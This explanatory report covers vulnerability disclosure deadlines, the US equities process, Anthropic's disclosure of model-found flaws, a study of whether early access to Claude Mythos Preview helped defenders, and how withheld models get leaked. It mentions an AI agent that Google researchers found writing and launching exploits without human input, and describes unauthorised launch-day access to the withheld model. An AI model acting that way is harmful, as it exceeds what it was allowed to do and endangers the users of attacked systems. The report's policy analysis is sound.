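| before 2015 | 90 days after its report |
| February 2015 | up to 14 days later if the maker has scheduled a patch |
| January 2020 | on day 90 by default, even if the maker fixes the flaw sooner |
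| 2021 | 30 days after the patch, if the patch arrives within 90 days |
| November 2026 | on day 90, with few exceptions |
| February 2027 | on day 60 |
| January 2028 | on day 30 |

MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) recounts that the 14 extra days followed a dispute in which Project Zero disclosed flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed in time. By 2020, software makers were fixing 97.7 percent of the flaws the team reported within the deadline, according to Project Zero's own blog, as cited by Security Magazine. This is fairly good evidence that large companies act when someone will enforce a deadline. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* explains that the next change gave businesses that use the software an additional 30 days to install a patch before anyone published the exploit mechanism.

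In July 2025 the team also began announcing some details early. Willis (2025) wrote that it would name the maker, the product and the date the deadline would expire within about a week of each report, but give no technical details. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that he had mixed feelings about this.

AI then disrupted this timetable. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that language models have made it more likely that several people, some of them malicious, will find the same bug. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that Project Zero now assumes, as an imperfect approximation, that they do so instantly. This made the 30-day delay after a patch pointless and even harmful, since users believed the flaw was still secret. The team also now finds several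 vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with the maker over each one.

Under the new rule, Project Zero alone decides when to disclose a flaw, based only on the date, with a few exceptions such as flaws already under attack. It ignores severity because attackers are no more likely to discover a more serious flaw. It also no longer has to settle whether a maker has really fixed the problem, which used to take several rounds of correspondence. Project Zero is shortening the deadline in stages because makers warned that after an abrupt change, some might give up on a deadline they could not meet, and others might rush to fix Project Zero's bugs while worse ones reported by other people waited.

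### The best length of delay

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu analysed this trade-off in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). According to the summary in Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), they derive the best delay for society between discovery and publication, during which the maker is supposed to write a patch. They argue that a maker left to itself will usually patch later than it should, because it pays for the patch while its customers suffer most of the damage from an attack. The threat of publication shifts some of that damage onto the maker, through lost reputation and angry customers. But publishing before a patch is ready lets any attacker exploit the flaw against any user.

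As an invented example, suppose a secret flaw does an average of 1 unit of damage a day, because an attacker may have found it, while a public flaw without a patch does 20. Without a deadline, the maker takes 120 days to release a patch, and the damage comes to 120. A 60-day deadline makes it finish in 60 days, which halves the damage. But if the maker needs 40 days even at full speed, a 10-day deadline leaves the flaw secret for 10 days and then public without a patch for 30, and the damage comes to 610. The best deadline here is 40 days, the shortest the maker can meet.

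If AI makes attackers five times as likely to find a secret flaw, each day of secrecy does 5 units of harm. Cutting the deadline from 60 days to 40 then prevents 100 units of harm instead of 20, but a 10-day deadline is still the worst choice. More rediscovery is a strong reason to cut time that makers don't need, but it doesn't help a maker that already needs all the time it has. So whether the new 30-day deadlines are wise depends on how fast people can produce fixes.

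### When the holder wants to use the flaw

Unlike Project Zero and CERT/CC, an intelligence agency can benefit from leaving a flaw unfixed, since it can use the flaw to spy on people. The American government decides whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equity" means an agency's stake in the outcome. The government published the rules in November 2017, after criticism that it was hoarding flaws and allegations that major cyberattacks had used some of them, according to Inside Privacy.

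*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosing a flaw the default unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. An agency that finds a new flaw submits it to the process, for which the National Security Agency (NSA) acts as secretariat. Any agency that claims a stake has five business days to state its position. The agencies try to agree on a recommendation, which a board with members from several agencies then ratifies or votes on. Private companies have no seats on the board, as the law firm Wiley noted in *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*.

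The board weighs four groups of considerations: the threat from the flaw, its possible value to the government, the effects on American companies, and the effects on relations with other countries (SiliconANGLE, 2017). If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must review the decision a year later. According to The Washington Times (2017), the government must also publish an annual report on the process. The newspaper's list of participants includes the NSA and the CIA, but also the Departments of Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, which have more to lose from insecure software than to gain from espionage.

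The public cannot check individual decisions under this arrangement, and the agency best known for exploiting flaws administers it. But at least one participant has a reason to argue for disclosure, and keeping a flaw secret requires a new decision each year.

### From a found flaw to an installed patch

Most flaws that models find go through coordinated disclosure, and Anthropic is unusually public about how it handles this process. Each flaw starts as a candidate, a crash or suspected vulnerability that the model has written up. Anthropic sends candidates to six outside security firms, starting with those that appear serious. The firms reproduce the problem, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainer.

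Confirming and reporting a flaw takes far longer than finding it. When Claude found one of its early bugs in Firefox, a researcher at Anthropic confirmed it on a separate machine, two colleagues did the same, and the team filed a report with a proposed patch. By then Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, asked Anthropic to send the rest in bulk without checking each one. Some maintainers have since made the same choice, and Anthropic sends them unchecked findings.

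The report itself is private. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it is labelled as an AI finding and includes a candidate patch where possible. Before sending a large batch to one project, Anthropic tries to agree on a pace the maintainers can manage. Partners in Project Glasswing at first had to keep their findings within the programme. In May, Anthropic began telling them they could share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public if they followed responsible disclosure (Quartz, 2026).

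Anthropic also publishes hashes of its findings, as it did in April. To make one, it puts the description, the location in the code, the steps to reproduce the flaw and other details into a file, then runs the file through a standard formula that turns any text into a fixed-length string. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the file, and changing a single comma would produce a different string. When Anthropic later releases the file, anyone can run the same formula and compare the result with the published hash. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company first publishes only the hash and a date, adds the finding's status and severity once the maintainer has the report, and names the project when the disclosure window closes.

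A matching hash proves that Anthropic had written that exact description by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real or important. The date listed beside the hash is weaker evidence than the hash because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash's first appearance online.

Until the end of 2026, a maintainer has 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw it has reported. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 days for everything else. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. After a patch comes out, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the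 patch. Project Zero recently abandoned this kind of wait as useless. The two teams agree that attackers have become faster, but they disagree about whether details still help an attacker who already has the patch.

Only users can complete the last step in fixing a software flaw. Even if a maintainer releases a perfect fix within a day, millions of machines can remain vulnerable for months, because administrators have to notice the update, test it and install it.

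### Why people are now the bottleneck

On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals as of 2 November 2026 for flaws that its models found in open-source software.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
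| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Only 1,862 of the reports went through the security firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, and some of those may be false alarms. The firms confirmed 94 percent of the candidates they reviewed as real, though that includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers will never fix. The rate may be lower among the roughly 31,000 candidates they have not reviewed, because they started with the ones that looked most serious.

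Maintainers had patched about one reported flaw in eight. Some of the others had only just received their reports, and some may have fixed a flaw without Anthropic noticing. The backlog of candidate flaws that have not yet reached maintainers is also growing. In June, when the dashboard was three weeks old, the analyst Patrick Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted 23,019 candidates, of which 1,596 had reached maintainers. He estimated that clearing the backlog at that pace would take about 2.4 years. By November Anthropic had sent more than three times as many reports, but the backlog had risen from about 21,400 to 32,900.

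Anthropic says independent human review is the limiting step on its own side. Automation could relieve part of this, and models already draft patches. But someone who knows the project has to decide whether a patch breaks anything else, and many projects have only one or two volunteers to do that. Anthropic has sometimes accidentally added to their work by reporting the same flaw more than once. In November it lowered its totals after discovering that many of its reports were duplicates.

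Garrity also noticed that ten findings were past the 90-day deadline and still unpublished, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. He thought the next month would show whether Anthropic meant to keep to its policy. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports were still overdue, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension was humane towards volunteers, and I suspect most of them were grateful, but Project Zero's record depends on software makers believing that it will publish when the deadline arrives.

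The shorter deadlines will test this further. As in the invented example above, they help if maintainers can patch faster, but one patch for every eight reports suggests that many cannot. Anthropic softens the effect by exempting findings that no human has reviewed. All these deadlines start when the maintainer receives the report, so none applies to a flaw still waiting in Anthropic's queue.

On 14 July 2026 the US government announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which President Trump had ordered in June. According to the text that Paul Hastings quotes, its tasks are to coordinate scanning so that groups do not search the same code, to find and validate flaws, and to set priorities for fixing them and distributing patches. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that Gold Eagle is based in the Treasury Department, with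 support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and that open-source providers are taking part. Participation is voluntary. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws.

Ranking is useful when there are thousands of reports and few people to act on them, and a shared list should spare maintainers some duplicates. But the White House said that Gold Eagle would use existing federal authorities and resources, and coordination does not make up for the shortage of programmers. By September, Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) was also describing similar state and private initiatives, so a company with a flaw to report has to choose where to send it.

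Lawyers at Mayer Brown (2026) thought key questions were still open two weeks after the launch. An obvious one is whether the NSA may use a flaw that a company submits for repair. The Treasury had to consult the agency's director when it set up the clearinghouse, but the White House did not answer this question in its announcement. Companies will want an answer before they hand over their most serious findings.

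### The PHP leak

In October 2026, word of two flaws in PHP got out before the fix. PHP is the programming language behind about 70 percent of the websites whose language is known. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. The PHP team rated them critical, at 9.2 out of 10, and planned to publish the flaws and the patches together at 2pm GMT on 21 October.

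On 20 October a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' catalogue numbers, which were supposed to stay secret until the patches came out. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the post contained no exploit and got the date and the severity score wrong, but revealed that the flaws allowed a server takeover and went back to PHP 5, a version from 2004. The security firm watchTowr confirmed that the numbers were genuine. The researcher Kevin Beaumont inferred from PHP's public pre-release builds which versions would contain the fix. Security agencies in Britain and the European Union told organisations to get ready, and the EU's agency suggested taking internet-facing applications offline if they could not be patched immediately.

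Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, three days before the forum post and four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Either someone had found a flaw independently or news of it had leaked earlier through another route. Several security companies saw attempts before the patches were released, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026), and mass activity began shortly afterwards.

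The patches did not end the problem either. Operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had installed. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) found that many servers were running outdated versions.

This case is a problem for anyone who relies on secrecy, because the PHP team did most things right and attackers were still faster. It also makes Project Zero's early notices look riskier than they did in 2025. A product name gives a human only a small hint, but someone with a capable model can have it search that product for flaws unattended.

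### Where the comparison with models holds

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April on the grounds that maintainers needed time to catch up, which is also the argument for coordinated disclosure of software flaws. According to Commey, giving selected defenders a model before the public has the same structure as delaying the publication of a flaw, except that the danger is an adversary getting an equivalent model, and the defenders' protective work takes the place of the patch.

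For the head start to be worth anything, a defender has to finish that work before an adversary gets an equivalent model and before the developer releases its own. Commey treats the waiting times as random, with a constant chance of success at every moment. If defenders finish at rate μ, adversaries succeed at rate λ and public release comes after time τ, the chance that a given defender finishes first is

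μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Suppose defenders need six months on average and adversaries need a year (μ = 2 and λ = 1 per year). A three-month window succeeds about 35 percent of the time, and a one-year window about 63 percent. Even an endless window succeeds only 67 percent of the time, because the adversary finishes first in a third of cases. Beyond a certain point, helping defenders work faster achieves more than extending the private window. Commey's model leaves out leaks by selected users and repairs that fail, so the real odds would be somewhat worse.

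### Where it breaks down

A software flaw is one mistake in one program, and the work of fixing it ends when users have installed the patch. A model can search any program for flaws, including programs that haven't been written yet. Defenders can fix everything that Mythos Preview finds now and still face new flaws later, so there is no obvious point at which they stop needing a head start. At best, they will clear the backlog of old, easy flaws and then check new code before it ships.

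Publishing a software flaw after it has been patched is fairly safe, because the information is useless against anyone who has updated. Releasing a model is never safe in that way, because the model has no patch and its abilities are the same after release as before. Safety classifiers are the nearest equivalent, but they restrict what users can get from the model and leave the ability in place.

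The financial incentives also differ. A researcher who reports a flaw may receive a reward, and gains nothing by keeping the flaw secret afterwards. A developer that withholds a model can earn money from it for as long as selected customers pay for access, and scarcity may even raise the model's value. The company that judges how dangerous the model is therefore has a financial interest in what it concludes.

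A withheld model resembles a software flaw that the NSA would like to keep secret, in that the holder has a use for it and outsiders cannot see the evidence. The equities process at least gives agencies with opposing interests a vote, presumes disclosure and requires a review after a year. Anthropic had no outside board, no presumption in favour of release and no date for a new decision when it withheld Mythos Preview.

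A fixed release date for withheld models, like CERT/CC's deadline for publishing software flaws, would be a poor remedy. Users can stop running a program once its flaw is published, but that wouldn't protect them from a model in an attacker's hands, and the model would be released on schedule even if its safeguards didn't work. A fixed date for reviewing the decision would avoid that risk. The developer would have to justify withholding the model again with current evidence, and someone who owns no shares in the company could have a say.

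In practice, competitors may set the deadline for fixing flaws. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. For a maintainer with a backlog of unfixed flaws, that forecast works much like a disclosure date that no one can extend.

### A head start in biology

Anthropic expects the same dilemma in other fields where one ability helps both attackers and defenders. Biology is the most worrying candidate. If a model could help design a dangerous virus, a developer might again want to give defenders time, but it is much less clear how they would use that time.

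The closest thing biology has to a patch is an update to the software that many companies making DNA to order use to screen for dangerous sequences. Researchers can report a gap in that software privately, as they would any other vulnerability. Microsoft researchers did this before publishing a 2025 study in *Science*, in which they used AI tools to redesign toxins so that screening programs missed them. The programs' makers had time to update their software before the study appeared. Coordinated disclosure therefore works for the part of biological defence that is software, but it does not stop a customer from going to a supplier that doesn't screen.

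The rest of the defence is physical: sensors that detect an unfamiliar pathogen in sewage, cleaner indoor air, stocks of masks, and vaccines and drugs that work against whole families of viruses. These take years to develop and pay for, and people cannot be immunised overnight the way a computer can be patched. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, and billions of people still had to be vaccinated.

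Much of this work also needs no access to the withheld model. A hospital can stock masks without knowing which virus a model could design, and a detailed list of possible viruses would itself be dangerous to share. Withholding the model would therefore mainly give governments and health services time to spend money on general protection. A head start of a few months might be enough to repair a browser, but it would barely cover procurement.

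## Whether early access made defenders safer

Project Glasswing is the first head start of this kind whose effects an outsider has measured. From April 2026 only a few dozen organisations had Claude Mythos Preview, so a researcher could compare them with organisations that lacked it. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (November 2026), Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London found that firms with access published more than twice as many flaws in their products as one would expect from the record of firms without it. Attackers exploited neither noticeably more nor noticeably fewer flaws in those products afterwards.

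### How the comparison works

Mosk studied 176,384 software flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026 in the CVE List, the international catalogue that assigns each published flaw a number, and another 720 that appear only in China's national database. He identified whose product each flaw affected and, in 73 percent of cases, who found it. He took the date of the first public evidence that attackers had used a flaw from two catalogues of known attacks, one kept by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and one by the security firm VulnCheck.

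The 13 firms he counts as having early access are Glasswing's twelve launch partners (including Anthropic) and IBM, which joined in May. He leaves out the 40 or so other organisations that got the model in April because Anthropic did not name them.

The number of published flaws might have risen after April even without early access, so Mosk used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change at firms with access to the change at firms without it. Suppose a firm with the model goes from 30 published flaws a month to 90, while a firm without it goes from 4 to 6. The first firm's count has tripled, and the second's has grown by a factor of 1.5. If whatever drove the second firm's growth also raised the first firm's count by a factor of 1.5, the remaining factor of 2 is the estimated effect of access.

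The comparison group had to be firms without access, so Mosk used 267 Chinese companies, from Huawei and Lenovo to router makers such as Tenda. Since September 2025 Anthropic has barred majority Chinese-owned companies from all its models, wherever they operate, so none could join Glasswing at any stage. Mosk followed both groups from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic also bars Russian firms, but the nine that Mosk could include had only ten flaws in the catalogue over that year, so adding them changed nothing.

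The method also assumes that the two groups' counts would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Nobody can observe that directly, but Mosk ran two reasonable checks. In the months before the partners got the model, their counts had not grown faster than the Chinese firms' counts. When he treated the launch as if it had happened a year earlier, he found no effect.

He then repeated the comparison with 26 large firms from outside China, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and several American banks. These firms resemble the partners more closely, but he could follow them only until the end of May, because Glasswing added about 150 unnamed organisations in June and any of the 26 might have been among them.

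### More flaws, including serious ones

The 13 firms increased their disclosures by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 flaws per firm per month on top of the previous 29. Flaws that allow above-average damage rose most, to about two and a half times their earlier number, and flaws that a stranger can exploit over a network without an account roughly doubled. Missing permission checks and similar mistakes, which no automatic test can confirm, increased about as much as memory errors, which AI finds easily because they make a program crash.

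The 120 percent rise is an average that gives each firm equal weight, so CrowdStrike counts as much as Microsoft. In raw numbers the rise was steeper, from 29 flaws per firm per month to 116, mostly because of Microsoft and Google.

The firms appear to have found new flaws rather than just published old reports they had been holding. The typical wait between reserving a catalogue number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited longer than three months did not change. Credited finds by the firms' own security teams, who had the model, rose from about 4 per firm per month to 32. Mosk considers this increase the most direct evidence that the model produced new discoveries, and it is hard to explain otherwise.

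The comparison with the 26 large non-Chinese firms gives a much smaller and less certain effect of about 40 percent. There are good reasons for it to be smaller. The comparison covers only two months after the launch, and firms usually fix a flaw before publishing it. Some of the 26 may also have had the model from the start, as unnamed members. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May said that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, but not whether Oracle was using Mythos Preview.

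Most of the increase came after that comparison ended, as Mosk's monthly averages for individual firms show.

| Flaws published per month | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (early access) | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google (early access) | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Apple (early access) | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Oracle (comparison firm) | 28 | 67 | 719 |
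| Tenda (Chinese) | 42 | 49 | 30 |

Oracle at first published far fewer flaws than Microsoft and Google, but it had overtaken both by the summer. The named partners' lead in publishing flaws was therefore brief, whether Oracle used Mythos Preview or another model.

The table also complicates the headline figure, because by September American firms could buy several strong models that their Chinese competitors could not. The comparison with Chinese firms therefore partly measures the value of American AI in general. Mosk tested for this by separating out the effect of Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that Anthropic released in February 2026. The increase he could attribute to Mythos Preview then fell from 120 percent to a little over 60 percent. This split is rough, because he attributes March's results to Opus even though the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview that month. Early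 access clearly helped firms find more flaws, but it probably did not double the number by itself.

### Fixing the flaws

If people are the bottleneck, the discovery of many new flaws should slow repairs. Mosk looked for a slowdown in the records of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend Micro that passes researchers' reports on to software makers and notes when each maker ships a fix. The partners took no longer to ship fixes than before, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. The teams behind Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu, who had no access to the model, also passed on fixes as quickly as before, typically within a day.

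That looks inconsistent with Anthropic's open-source programme, where maintainers had patched only about one in eight reported flaws by November. The results differ partly because Microsoft can pay people to write patches and a volunteer project cannot. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, customers used a weaker public model to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributed this speed to companies repairing their own code rather than waiting for volunteers.

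Mosk could measure repair times only for flaws that had been fixed and published, so his figures leave out any still waiting in a company's queue. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, but his estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month from the 13 firms combined. The partners may have been repairing the rest quietly or falling behind, and public records don't show which.

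### Outside researchers moved elsewhere

Large software makers also depend on outside researchers, who are paid bounties for finding flaws in their products. These researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, and from April they were competing with in-house teams that had it. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. He compared them by how much of their work that year was on the partners' products.

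Researchers who had worked only on those products reported 57 percent fewer flaws in them after the launch than would be expected from researchers who had never worked on them. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the products of other non-Chinese companies, and were as likely as before to be active in a given month. This looks like good news for everyone else, because experienced researchers moved to software the model had not yet searched.

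Most researchers get credit for a flaw only occasionally. For the 981 who had done most of their work on partners' products, the drop is small, about one flaw per person every two years. Part of the drop may continue a decline that began in 2025, before anyone had the model.

Although the partners lost some experienced outside helpers, they gained many more new ones. Outside reports to the 13 firms tripled, from about 18 to 54 per firm per month, and most of the increase came from people whom nobody had credited in 2024. If Mythos Preview had left little for outsiders to find, these newcomers should have stayed away too. Perhaps many of them were using public AI models, and the veterans left as much because of this new competition as because of the partners' in-house teams. Mosk's data do not show which tools people used.

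### What happened to attacks

Finding flaws is useful only if it leaves attackers with fewer flaws to exploit. Mosk counted a flaw as exploited if evidence of a real attack appeared within a fixed time after publication, so that recent flaws would not look safer just because attackers had less time to use them. He separately counted zero-days, which he defines as flaws that attackers were already using when the maker published them. These figures show how the shares changed at the 13 firms, compared with each control group.

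| Share of published flaws | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| exploited within one month | down 0.9 points from 1.4% | no clear change |
| exploited within three months | no clear change | down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| already exploited at publication | down 0.8 points from 1.2% | down 0.9 points from 1.4% |

The number of exploited flaws did not change measurably. Both before and after the launch, the 13 firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The fall of 0.9 points from 1.4 percent, a drop of about two thirds, therefore does not show that the partners became much harder to attack.

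Both can be true. Suppose a group of firms publishes 500 flaws in a month and attackers exploit 7 of them. The firms then get a model that finds 900 more flaws, none of which any attacker knew about or goes on to exploit.

| | Flaws published | Exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 | 7 | 1.4% |
| After, if the model prevents nothing | 1,400 | 7 | 0.5% |
| After, if it prevents four exploited flaws | 1,400 | 3 | 0.2% |

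In the middle row, the share falls by 0.9 points even though attackers do as much damage as before. The 13 real firms went from roughly 380 published flaws a month to 1,500, so this kind of dilution is enough to produce the whole decline. Mosk makes this point himself. Many zero-days are discovered when someone catches an attack in progress, but flaws found by scanning code are not. Adding many scanned flaws therefore lowers the share almost automatically.

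The result still addresses the worry that disclosure helps attackers. Publishing a flaw shows attackers where to look, and the partners published many more flaws than before. People wrote public exploit code for about the same share of these flaws as before, so the number of flaws with such code rose by about two thirds. A public forecasting system also rated the new flaws as likely to be exploited as earlier ones. If attackers had used the new flaws as readily as the old, the number of exploited flaws would have risen too, but Mosk found no sign of that. He suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws they expect to gain the most from.

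He has too little data to show much more. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in flaws exploited within three months runs from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of almost 40 percent, which is consistent with either a large success or a modest failure.

Showing that early access prevented attacks would require a fall in the number of zero-days in the partners' products, relative to similar firms' products, over a long enough period. Six months is too short, because attackers had already developed before the launch most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The partners' products also have only about four zero-days a month. If the model prevented a quarter of them, the six-month total would fall from 24 to 18, which could easily happen by chance.

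More direct evidence would show that defenders and attackers are finding the same flaws. It would be close to proof if investigators seized a criminal group's secret exploits and found that several had stopped working because of patches for flaws the model had found. Anthropic's published hashes could also help. When attackers are caught using a new zero-day in open-source software, Anthropic could reveal whether its model had already described that flaw, and how long before. A high rate of matches would mean that each patch has a fair chance of disabling an exploit that an attacker already has.

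### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic hand-picked its launch partners. Unlike typical companies, they have large security teams and would probably have adopted new tools early anyway. Comparing each firm with its own past removes differences that stay constant, such as size, but doesn't account for a firm that was already about to speed up. The partners did not diverge from other firms before they got the model, which makes this less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

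The Chinese group is also an odd match for Microsoft and Apple. Five companies, three of which make home routers, account for about two thirds of its flaws. The first evidence of attacks on Chinese products appears a median of 175 days after publication, compared with the day of publication for the partners. Within the three-month window, Mosk had only eight exploited flaws at Chinese firms to compare with 59 at the partners. The 26 non-Chinese firms are the better comparison for attacks.

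Since 2021, Chinese law has required software makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days and barred researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. This does not distort the comparison as long as the rules stayed the same throughout. But if Beijing had reacted to Mythos Preview by telling firms to keep quiet, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the partners would have looked more productive than they were. Mosk found instead that after the launch Chinese firms published 62 of their own flaws a month, up from 46, and that more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products. He acknowledges that the authorities might have withheld flaws that never reached any public database.

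Other researchers do not yet appear to have published a reply to the study.

### What other counts show

Epoch AI (2026) counted serious flaws published by 21 major software makers and open-source projects, including several Glasswing partners and non-partners such as Adobe, Samsung and SAP. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the monthly record was about 490. The total reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Epoch AI cautions that some of the increase may come from greater interest in looking for flaws, and that the totals change as people revise severity ratings.

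The rise then spread well beyond large companies. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), all contributors to the CVE List together published 17,223 flaws in November 2026, up from 3,009 in November 2025. Epoch AI's monthly figures also show that by the end of September the year's total had passed the full-year forecast in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Only a small fraction of the organisations that reported these flaws had early access, which is another reason not to credit Glasswing with the whole surge.

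Mozilla, one of the partners with early access, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cyber Daily (2026) reported that Firefox went from 76 security fixes in March to 423 in April. Another partner, Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its staff judged that the model raised false alarms at a lower rate than human testers. Anthropic also described a bank where the model helped detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. This is a rare example of a specific crime being prevented, although it involved spotting fraud rather than finding a software flaw.

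In October, Anthropic gave its largest figure yet, saying that Glasswing partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The company surveyed only some partners and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. By comparison, the worldwide total of published flaws for those four months was about 30,000. Many of the partners' finds must be in private code, and others may still be waiting for a fix. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's total, so it is best treated as a rough indication of scale.

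That secrecy has annoyed otherwise sympathetic people. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) welcomed the large number of flaws found but thought there was "something fishy" about how few had patches, and called the lack of detail a big problem. At that point, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic had already acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

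The harshest assessment is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about half a percent of the year's total, and attackers had exploited two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But Glasswing was meant to get flaws fixed before attackers noticed them, and in the data a flaw fixed in time looks the same as one that never mattered. Two is also not far from the normal number, since in Mosk's data attackers exploit about one percent of flaws within three months of publication, which would be about four out of 442.

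VulnCheck also misreads a sharp rise in duplicates as evidence that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a flaw that its own models had reported twice. In *Glasswing*, a German review of these figures, Cornelißen (2026) notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, not what Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products.

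VulnCheck's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. The free scans that Anthropic began offering open-source projects in October leave more of the checking to maintainers. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. That is 24 percent of the reports they had assessed, far below the 94 percent that Anthropic's outside reviewers confirm, though curl is only one project and its code is unusually well tested.

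### Patches that nobody installs

Mosk could see when a company published a fix but not whether anyone installed it, which may be the most important gap in the evidence. Project Zero already assumes that attackers learn about a flaw as soon as a patch is released, and attackers can now automate exploiting it. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI system that Google's security researchers found exploiting already patched flaws without human input.

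More disclosures could make well-run companies safer and leave those that are slow to patch worse off. Someone would have to count victims to find out, because a count of exploited flaws includes each flaw only once, whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand.

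## How a withheld model can be stolen or leaked

Withholding a model gives defenders a head start only while attackers lack access to it. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a few people the company had not vetted reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview. They could send the model requests but did not have a copy of it, which limits the damage such an incident can do.

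| What gets out | What the taker gains | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| News that the model exists | a goal for rivals, a target for intruders | no, but the news alone does little harm |
| Use through someone else's account | the model's abilities, under that account's limits | yes, by closing the account |
| A partial copy, made by distillation | some of the model's skills in another model | no, though it can cut off further answers |
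| The weights | the whole model, without monitoring or blocks | no |

A developer completely and permanently loses control of a model only when its weights are stolen or leaked. But unauthorized use can also have lasting effects, because an intruder who gets ten working exploits out of the model in an afternoon still has them after the developer closes the account.

### The March leak and the launch-day intrusion

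In March, a security lapse left draft announcements of Anthropic's Mythos model in a database that anyone could open. Before Anthropic announced the model, Fortune reported that it existed, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalls in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. A draft announcement tells people who hunt for unreleased models that there is one to find, though it doesn't help them break into a computer.

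Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a handful of members of a private online forum had got into Mythos Preview on launch day and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person who asked for anonymity. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the forum was a Discord channel and that the group provided screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

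The method seems to have been simple. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had some legitimate access. The group used this access and guessed where Anthropic hosted the model, based on how it had set up earlier ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some of the group's knowledge of those earlier setups came from data hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

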